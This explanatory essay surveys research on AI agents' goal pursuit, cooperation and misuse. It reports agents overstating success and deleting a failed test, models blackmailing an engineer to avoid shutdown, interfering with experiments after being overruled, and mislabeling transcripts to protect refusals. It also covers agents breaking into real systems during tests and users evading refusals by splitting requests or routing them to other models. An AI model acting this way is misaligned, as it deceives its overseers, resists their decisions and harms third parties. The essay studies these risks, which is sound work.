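*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested language models in a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven shared one pool, a player got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so it always earned more by keeping everything. But each player earned 12 more tokens a round if everyone contributed fully than if nobody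 contributed.

Players could also choose between two groups, one of which allowed rewards and punishments. Spending a token there either gave another player one token or took three away. Some of the models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Free-riding here means contributing five tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Tokens earned per round |
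|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

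On average, the reasoning models earned about 41 tokens a round and the other models about 45.5. One response from o1-mini included the statement "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This was true for each copy, but together the copies earned about what they would have if none had contributed. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

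The results for reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap, however. GPT-4o-mini never free-rode but earned less than three of the reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, compared with five for the others. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so something else about how the company trained them might explain the difference.

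The three versions of o3-mini give a cleaner comparison, because they are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. As reasoning increased, contributions rose but earnings fell. Punishment may partly explain the lower earnings, because each punishment destroys four tokens in all, and the model used about one punishment for every five rewards at low reasoning effort but nearly nine for every ten at high effort. Free-riding fell before it rose, so the experiment doesn't show that more reasoning always leads to more free-riding.

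The researchers didn't tell the models what to aim for, so we can't say the models that earned less failed at their goal. These models are also much weaker than today's best. Still, the experiment shows that a system can be good at working out its own best move and still do badly when it plays with others like itself.

An earlier experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), suggests the opposite. Groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Only the most powerful models managed to use the resource sustainably, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes groups of five copies of a model, each of which privately decides how much to harvest every month. If the resource falls below five units, it collapses and none of them can harvest any more.

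The models may have failed because they didn't foresee what would happen if everyone took too much. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 fish, and whatever the fishers leave doubles each month up to that limit. Starting with a full lake, five fishers can take ten fish each every month indefinitely, but if they take 20 each, none will be left. A fisher who doesn't see this makes a mistake that hurts everyone, including themselves. The researchers therefore also tried telling the models how much everyone could take before the stock shrank.

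These findings are compatible. Better reasoning helps when a group is ruining itself through lack of foresight, and the models in the fishery could also negotiate. In the public goods game, players couldn't talk, and their labels changed each round, so they couldn't build reputations. Thinking further ahead gave a selfish player much less reason to contribute.

### What would let rational agents cooperate?

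If agents expect to meet again, cheating now can reduce what they gain later. Salib and Goldstein describe a buyer and a seller who have no contract. In each deal, each gains 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Suppose each stays honest until the other cheats, and then cheats in every later deal. Honesty is then the better choice as long as the chance of another deal is above 50%. At 90%, honesty is worth an average of 30 in total and cheating 14.

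Repeated dealing can fail to keep agents honest if both sides know which deal will be the last. Neither has a reason to be honest in the last deal, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Perfectly rational agents can therefore do worse than people who would feel bad about cheating. Repetition also doesn't deter an attack that leaves nobody to retaliate.

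Enforceable contracts work even for a single deal, because a court can make cheating unprofitable. But the court must be stronger than either party, so contracts can support trade between people and moderately powerful AI systems but can't guarantee that neither side will try to overthrow the legal system.

Agents that could read each other's code might be able to cooperate without a court. Suppose each prisoner must send a program to answer the police, and each program can read the other. One prisoner sends a program that stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise confesses. The other prisoner, even if as selfish as before, does best to send the same program, because both prisoners then get 2 years, while sending any other program would get the second prisoner at least 10.

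Real agents would have to understand the code they were reading and know that it was the code actually running. That is hard when an AI's goals are spread across billions of numbers. Parfit notes that if deception is possible, it may be better still to seem trustworthy and break promises in secret. Openness could also make threats more effective, since an agent could prove that it would carry them out.

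Cooperation between agents isn't always good for everyone else. If the two prisoners are guilty, the police have good reason to keep them from trusting each other. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs, partly to make it harder for them to act together against people. If AI systems could read one another's code but we couldn't, they might be able to make agreements with each other that they couldn't make with us.

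## Do today's most capable AI agents pursue goals single-mindedly?

Real AI agents may not have one clear aim and always choose whatever serves it best, as paperclip maximisers, reward-seekers and selfish prisoners do. One hypothesis is that systems pursue goals more coherently as they become more capable, so any harm they do will come from steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Another is that they will keep failing at hard tasks in inconsistent ways, and the harm will be mostly accidental. An agent that steadily pursues a bad goal may work around attempts to stop it, while one that fails at random won't, though it could still do serious damage, such as wrecking a power station.

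### Consistent errors and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared the hypotheses by running AI models many times on the same task and splitting their average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

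Suppose an agent should make exactly 100 paperclips a day, and we measure its error as the average squared difference from 100. If it always makes 80, its error is 400, all from bias. If it makes 80 on half the days and 120 on the others, its error is still 400, but all from variance. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. An agent that makes 70 or 110 equally often averages 90, so its squared bias is 100, its variance is 400, and its error-incoherence is 80%. If it instead makes 80 or 110 equally often, its error falls from 500 to 250, but its error-incoherence rises to 90%. An agent can therefore become more accurate while a larger share of its remaining error comes from variance.

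Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Because hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. The longer runs were still much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. But instructing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it.

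Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow the path consistently.

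Averaging the answers from ten runs cuts the variance to about a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged. This is a good way to improve a quiz answer, but it doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve. Rewarding the wrong thing is known as the King Midas problem, and it is among the cases that writers on AI risk fear most.

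Their measure can also make a dangerous agent look harmlessly incoherent. Suppose a model should never blackmail anyone, and we count each run with blackmail as an error of 1 and every other run as 0. If the model blackmails someone in a fraction q of its runs, the squared bias is q², the variance is q(1 − q), and the error-incoherence is 1 − q. A model that blackmails someone in 10% of runs would score 90%, even if it planned each blackmail carefully to serve a goal. Inconsistency between runs therefore doesn't show that an agent is incoherent within a run. The models in the study also date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best ones now.

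### Running a shop

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models can stick to one goal for a long time by having them run a simulated vending machine business. Each task is very simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs, which made them less successful at their own goal. A paperclip maximiser with this weakness would probably fail before it could threaten anyone. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies a related weakness, the tendency of an agent to move away from its original objective over time.

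Researchers have since made these tests harder. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and a version in which several agents each run a machine and compete with one another. Agents have also had some success outside simulations. In an experiment called Project Vend, an AI agent runs a profitable shop in an office, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

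An agent that is good at business can harm other people instead of itself. Anthropic reports that in one business evaluation, its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Price-fixing can raise an agent's profits at its customers' expense, and a test that scores only the final bank balance would count the higher profits as a success. *AutoVend* cautions that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

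### From blackmail to perfect scores

In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic placed models from many developers in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The blackmail harmed another person to serve the agent's goal, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke harmful behavior, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work.

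Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training on text, and that later safety training did too little to discourage it. That training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools.

The company tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well. Practice in advising other people would probably not have made so much difference if Claude had been firmly committed to survival at any cost.

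The perfect scores may still be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. Claude Haiku 4.5 frequently remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic left the full results for this group of scenarios out of its system card, the document the company publishes about a new model. In a passage Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic writes that it does not trust the model's behaviour in these scenarios to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

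### What models do when they suspect a test

A scheming agent would have good reason to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This awareness also seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of test transcripts, the analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

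Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they examined behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a schemer.

Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. Perhaps an agent that thinks it is in a test of programming skill ignores a warning that it would take seriously in real use.

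This is mildly reassuring about the models' everyday behaviour, but it also means a model that always guessed a test's purpose correctly could score well no matter how it behaved elsewhere. More capable models would probably guess correctly more often.

### Goals that nobody assigned

The 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model works on an experiment that will alter another AI system in a way it has objected to, and its human colleagues have overruled the objection. In another, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding a suspicious payment from investors. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model. These are some of the results:

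| Model | Interfered with the experiment openly | Interfered secretly | Tampered with records in the fraud scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 1 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

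Models disobeyed people in the experiment scenario, apparently for moral reasons, while many obeyed in the fraud scenario when they should have refused. Sonnet 4.6 often overruled its colleagues but never tampered with the founder's records, while Grok 4.3 rarely overruled anyone and almost always tampered with the records. Opus 4.8 did fairly well in both scenarios, so a model can respect people's decisions and still refuse to help with fraud. But twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and the researchers had adjusted the scenarios to bring out failures in some models more than others.

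The fraud scenario also shows how much a single model's behaviour can vary. GPT-5.5 helped mislead the investors in one run and refused in another. In a third, it helped at first, then secretly warned the investors without telling the founder. The hot mess hypothesis fits this variation better than the idea of a model with one fixed goal.

Another experiment fits it much less well. The researchers asked models to judge transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The models only had to say whether it had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers said this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When they said the "compliant" label would be used to discourage the behaviour it described, the error rate fell to 3%. Random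 mistakes wouldn't depend so strongly on the consequences of the label. In some of its reasoning, the model wrote that it wanted to protect the refusals.

Letting the judges decline reduced the problem, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 17% of the time when the truthful one would have discouraged refusals. Models from other companies were much less affected, perhaps because the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially inclined to defend. The wrong labels harmed the people who relied on them. In this experiment, Claude quite consistently pursued a moral goal that nobody had assigned.

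### Are language agents safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents make a catastrophe less likely. Such an agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences and calls a language model to reason about them, like the program that planned the Valentine's Day party. Developers can state what they want in ordinary words instead of turning it into a numerical reward. The language model can already infer much of what people mean, including that a request for paperclips is not permission to kill anyone. People can also read and change the agent's plans.

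They are probably right that a modern agent would not misunderstand a request for paperclips as badly as Bostrom's machine seems to. But as Häggström and Dung argue, an agent can understand a moral limit without respecting it. In one small example, Fable 5 fixed prices after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic's account of where the blackmail came from also suggests that a model learning from text can pick up bad behaviour along with moral understanding.

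A model's written plans may also be misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. It relied on the models' written reasoning to conclude that they did so because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, the company concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the worst case because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

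Salib and a co-author make a related case in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Language models became excellent reasoners largely by imitating people, and their goals in conversation seem vaguely human. It is hard to imagine one using up the solar system to keep counting the same pile of paperclips. The older arguments had led people to expect that much better reasoning would make a system behave more like a maximiser.

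They give two reasons to worry anyway. First, developers now train models to reason by rewarding correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that can look alien to people, so it might make models less like humans and more like maximisers. Second, even a humanlike AI could be dangerous, because humans fight one another over scarce resources.

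Some evidence supports the worry about training. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for maximising its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to exploit its opponent and also became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as one about sharing money. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained on four games with hidden loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

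But rewarding a model for results does not always make it worse. Anthropic looked for the source of Claude's biased reasoning and found examples of it in this kind of training, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the bias. The effect of such training seems to depend a good deal on what developers reward.

### Reckless about the task

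The security tests provide some of the best evidence about how the most capable agents pursue a goal. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

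Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and the models kept to the exercise they had been given, although some tried to stop. Anthropic calls their behaviour reckless, meaning they were willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, tried to avoid oversight or coordinated with other agents. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, which would care about paperclips for as long as it existed, these models seem to have cared about an exercise only while they were doing it. This makes a long-term plot less likely, but the models still entered organisations' systems.

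The incidents also show some of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues describe. One model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. So the models could pursue a task coherently for many hours, but whether they respected a limit depended partly on chance and small differences in the evidence.

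Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. Anthropic judged that these had minimal real-world impact. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department about a homicide, saying "I may have information regarding this case", and left the name and contact fields empty. This served no obvious lasting goal. The agent seems to have completed the form because it was there, and the burden fell on the police. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

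Agents also mislead the people they work for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Zhang did not count how often agents understated their success, but this is presumably rare, since an agent usually has more to gain from looking successful. Random errors would go in both directions about equally often, so this points to a consistent bias. A user who trusts the agent's report may not discover the problem until the software fails.

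OpenAI found similar faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in September it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra was highly deceptive and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had described Astra as state of the art in several fields, including software engineering and science. However, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authority and reported its actions honestly.

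Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, did harm less often in a simulated version of the most serious security incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more reckless, though 30% is still alarming. The two later models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real use. Its tests before release had given no warning that Mythos 5 could be so reckless, partly because none of them mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

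## Would more advanced agents reduce the dangers of dual-use technology?

Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests because it was trying to finish an exercise. Criminals and spies would like it to break into systems deliberately. Many of a capable agent's skills, including finding weaknesses in computer systems, are dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and destructive purposes.

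Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, an experimental scheme for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate to become a US standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and it led HAWK's designers to withdraw the scheme as a candidate.

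The discovery of a weakness in HAWK did no harm, because nobody was using the scheme yet and Anthropic had told the designers in June. A thief who found a similar weakness in a scheme that banks relied on would have kept it secret.

More advanced AI might make dual-use technology less dangerous in two main ways. An AI with sound values could refuse to help people who want to do harm, which an ordinary tool can't do. Very capable AI could also protect humanity from dangerous technologies in general, including those unrelated to AI.

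### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that building an AI that refuses bad users involves a trade-off. They consider future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work and could dominate humanity if it tried. If it does whatever its user wants, a user who wants to rule the world can use it to do so. If it acts on its own values, no user can direct it, but those values may not be the ones its makers intended, and people could still lose control of their future.

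Whether more advanced agents would reduce these dangers depends largely on whose wishes they serve. An AI that obeys every user could help the most malicious one harm others, and restricting it to its developer's orders would still let the developer misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AI could in principle serve everyone whose interests matter morally, leaving no outsiders for it to harm. They therefore deny that an aligned AI is by definition open to misuse. But an AI that serves everyone still has to choose between people who want incompatible things, and someone with access to its internal workings could retrain it to serve only that person.

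The danger also depends on whether the AI's goals change when people's goals do. Suppose a government trains an AI to share its present goals, and a dictator then seizes power. An AI that keeps the old goals may resist the dictator, while one that always adopts the government's current goals will obey. The first AI is safer in this case, but it would be more dangerous if the old goals were mistaken and a better government wanted to correct them.

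Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then ask how existing safety techniques affect the risk of misuse:

| Technique | How it works | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Developers alter activity inside the network that corresponds to traits such as honesty | Raises the risk, because the same method can make a system less honest or more obedient to a bad user |
| Human feedback and "constitutional AI" | Training rewards answers that people, or another AI, rate as helpful, honest and harmless | Probably raises it overall, because a helpful and honest system is also more useful to a criminal |
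| Corrigibility | The system lets people correct its goals | Raises it, because whoever controls the system can give it bad goals |
| Robustness | The system behaves reliably even when it receives unusual or deceptive inputs | Probably lowers it, because users find the system harder to trick |

Training a model to be harmless helps prevent misuse, but users keep finding prompts that get around this training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with a prompt, but only people with access to its internals can exploit representation engineering. If a company publishes the model's weights, everyone has that access. Making a system robust against redirection also has a drawback, because nobody could then correct a bad goal.

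Agency involves a similar trade-off. A system needs goals to try to resist misuse, and a very capable agent that tries should usually succeed. But the more agency a system has, the more dangerous it is if its goals are wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also note that today's agents are easier to misuse than simpler chatbots, because there are more ways to attack them.

They call the matter "necessarily speculative", and they expect a trade-off mainly because a system nobody can steer is useless to criminals too. That is plausible, but companies would make their systems steerable even if they cared nothing about safety, because customers won't pay for a system that ignores them. Much of the added risk of misuse therefore comes with having useful AI at all, and giving up alignment research would not remove it.

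A version of the trade-off already exists in today's models, where a model that is hard to use for fraud may also be hard for its developers to correct. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, rarely tampered with records in the fraud scenario described earlier, but it also gave false labels to protect other models' tendency to refuse.

### Capable machines without goals

If an agent's own goals are part of the danger, developers could try to build a capable AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked whether a drug would cure a disease, the system would estimate the chance and explain its estimate,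 without having any goal that the answer could advance.

Even a system without goals could influence events through its predictions. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose an election might keep the candidate's supporters from voting. Under the proposal, people would therefore ask the Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. Its training would also not depend on what happens in the real world after it answers, so it could not learn to make its predictions come true.

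A Scientist AI could help human researchers, including those trying to build smarter AI safely, and it could act as a guardrail on agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contends that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. This is a promising way to deal with misalignment, but the guardrail depends on accurate estimates, which are hardest to check for actions that nobody has tried before.

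It is less clear how the design would prevent misuse. A terrorist could ask a Scientist AI which plan would kill the most people, much as Armstrong's paperclip-making AI consults its oracle. The guardrail could block the answer, but whoever ran the system could remove the guardrail. So although a Scientist AI would lower the risk from the machine's own goals, it could leave people more exposed to misuse by its owners.

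Some people argue that a catastrophe doesn't require the AI to be an agent, because a highly capable AI could be used by people who supply the planning and the understanding of how to gain power. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had no goals, and the people behind it did the planning. An intelligence agency might similarly use an AI that is far better than any human at breaking into computers and persuading people. Officials would decide whom to target, when to strike and when to hide, and the AI would carry out each step. If they took permanent control of the world, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because everyone else would have permanently lost their say in the future.

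The officials and their AI together form a capable agent with a bad goal, so the usual arguments about agents already cover this case. But whether people or machines do the planning makes a practical difference. Human conspirators have to communicate, trust accomplices and sleep, and police can arrest them. Nobody can personally direct thousands of AI systems at once. These limits weaken as people hand more of the planning to machines. However, machines that need human direction may come first, so people could face catastrophic misuse before they face a superintelligent agent with goals of its own.

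### What refusals can and can't stop

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist, several criminals and a state spy each kept up attacks on many victims. According to Anthropic, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Human attackers chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI did much of the work in between. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had described this division of work as a fundamental shift when a Chinese state-sponsored group adopted it. Less than a year later, the company found it among every class of attacker it investigated.

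Refusals and filters had some effect. One researcher used Claude for weeks to plan experiments on a dangerous strain of bird flu, but Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave only limited help, mostly clerical. Only one of the misuse cases involved the company's most capable models, and in that case someone used a model's answers to train another AI without permission.

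Determined users also found ways around the safeguards. A group in Yemen that was developing weapons hid its purpose and divided the work among many conversations, so that no single one revealed the whole project. Claude refused many of the group's requests, but not all. The operator of another service set it up to send biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, but the operator returned within days.

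This shows a limit on what one well-behaved agent can achieve. If two models are equally capable and one refuses, a malicious user will go to the other. Refusals still help when the alternative is much weaker, as in the bird flu case, or when trying several models makes the user easier to catch.

Good values are also of little use to an agent that doesn't know what its work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. Greater intelligence might have made some of them suspicious, but even a perfectly moral superintelligence can't tell from a question alone whether a vaccine researcher or a weapon-maker is asking it, if both use the same words.

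Dangerous requests are also hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose an AI receives a million biology questions, of which 100 come from people planning to do harm. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 innocent ones, and let one dangerous request through. A stricter filter might catch that one, but would probably block thousands more people doing medical research.

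A more capable agent could better tell harmful requests from legitimate ones by asking follow-up questions, noticing gaps in a cover story or connecting conversations that look unrelated. Much of this improvement would come from knowing more about its users. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from two projects that used Claude for toxin research that could have led to new medicines or to poisons. Anthropic's filters had let most of the work through by design, because they were built to keep novices from making known weapons. The company now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

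These cases don't show how common misuse is, since Anthropic chose the most notable ones and can only report those it detects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. It checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic has nevertheless become more cautious about releasing models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026) says the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. Because holding back a product means giving up revenue, the pause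 is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't yet trust its models and filters to turn away people who would misuse them. The pause doesn't affect models that people can already use, or those of other companies.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect laws and institutions to involve fewer trade-offs than technical methods. Slowing a race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and checking customers' identities could each reduce the danger from bad users without making AI systems less aligned. Openly publishing powerful models is harder to judge because it lets independent researchers study them and keeps a few companies from holding all the power, but also makes them available to everyone who wants to misuse them.

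### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A more ambitious hope is that AI will protect us from other technologies even when the dangerous people don't ask an AI for help. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom explains why we might need such protection by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one mainly by luck.

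Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Only states have been able to build them, because they require materials that are very difficult to produce. Nobody knew the materials would be so hard to produce until physicists worked it out. If people could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few angry individuals could have destroyed many cities.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls today's "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from secretly breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use almost any weapon. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident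 that it is false. Devastation in his sense can fall short of an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed 15% of the world's population would count, though humanity might recover from it.

The risk from a weapon depends heavily on how many people can make it. Suppose that each person who can make some weapon has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of using it to kill as many people as possible. If 1,000 people can make it, we should expect one attack every 10,000 years, and if 50 million can, five a year. A police force that stopped 99% of those attacks would still miss one every 20 years. To bring the rate down to one in 10,000 years, it would have to stop 99.998%.

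Better policing of individuals would not remove every danger Bostrom describes. A new weapon might give each of two states a reason to strike first. A technology might also lead billions of people to each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a more severe version of climate change. Both cases would require some way to make states cooperate, which Fearon's rivals also need when neither can trust the other to keep a deal.

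Bostrom suggested in 2003 that superintelligence could help with the dangers of dual-use technology. His main example was nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, which people might use to make terrible weapons. If superintelligence came first, it could help us deal with nanotechnology safely. Otherwise, we would have to survive nanotechnology without that help and then face the risks of superintelligence as well. The best time to build superintelligence depends on how large each risk is.

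Such a system might warn people about a dangerous line of research before anyone pursued it, develop vaccines quickly, or check whether states were keeping an agreement. In a modest example of protection by AI, Claude found the weakness in HAWK before anyone relied on the scheme. Amodei expects AI to be among our best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously.

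### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI could also make us discover dangerous technologies much faster. If it let scientists make a century's discoveries in ten years, governments would have a tenth of the time to recognise and respond to a catastrophically dangerous one. The hope that AI will protect us therefore depends on it speeding up defence at least as much as the danger.

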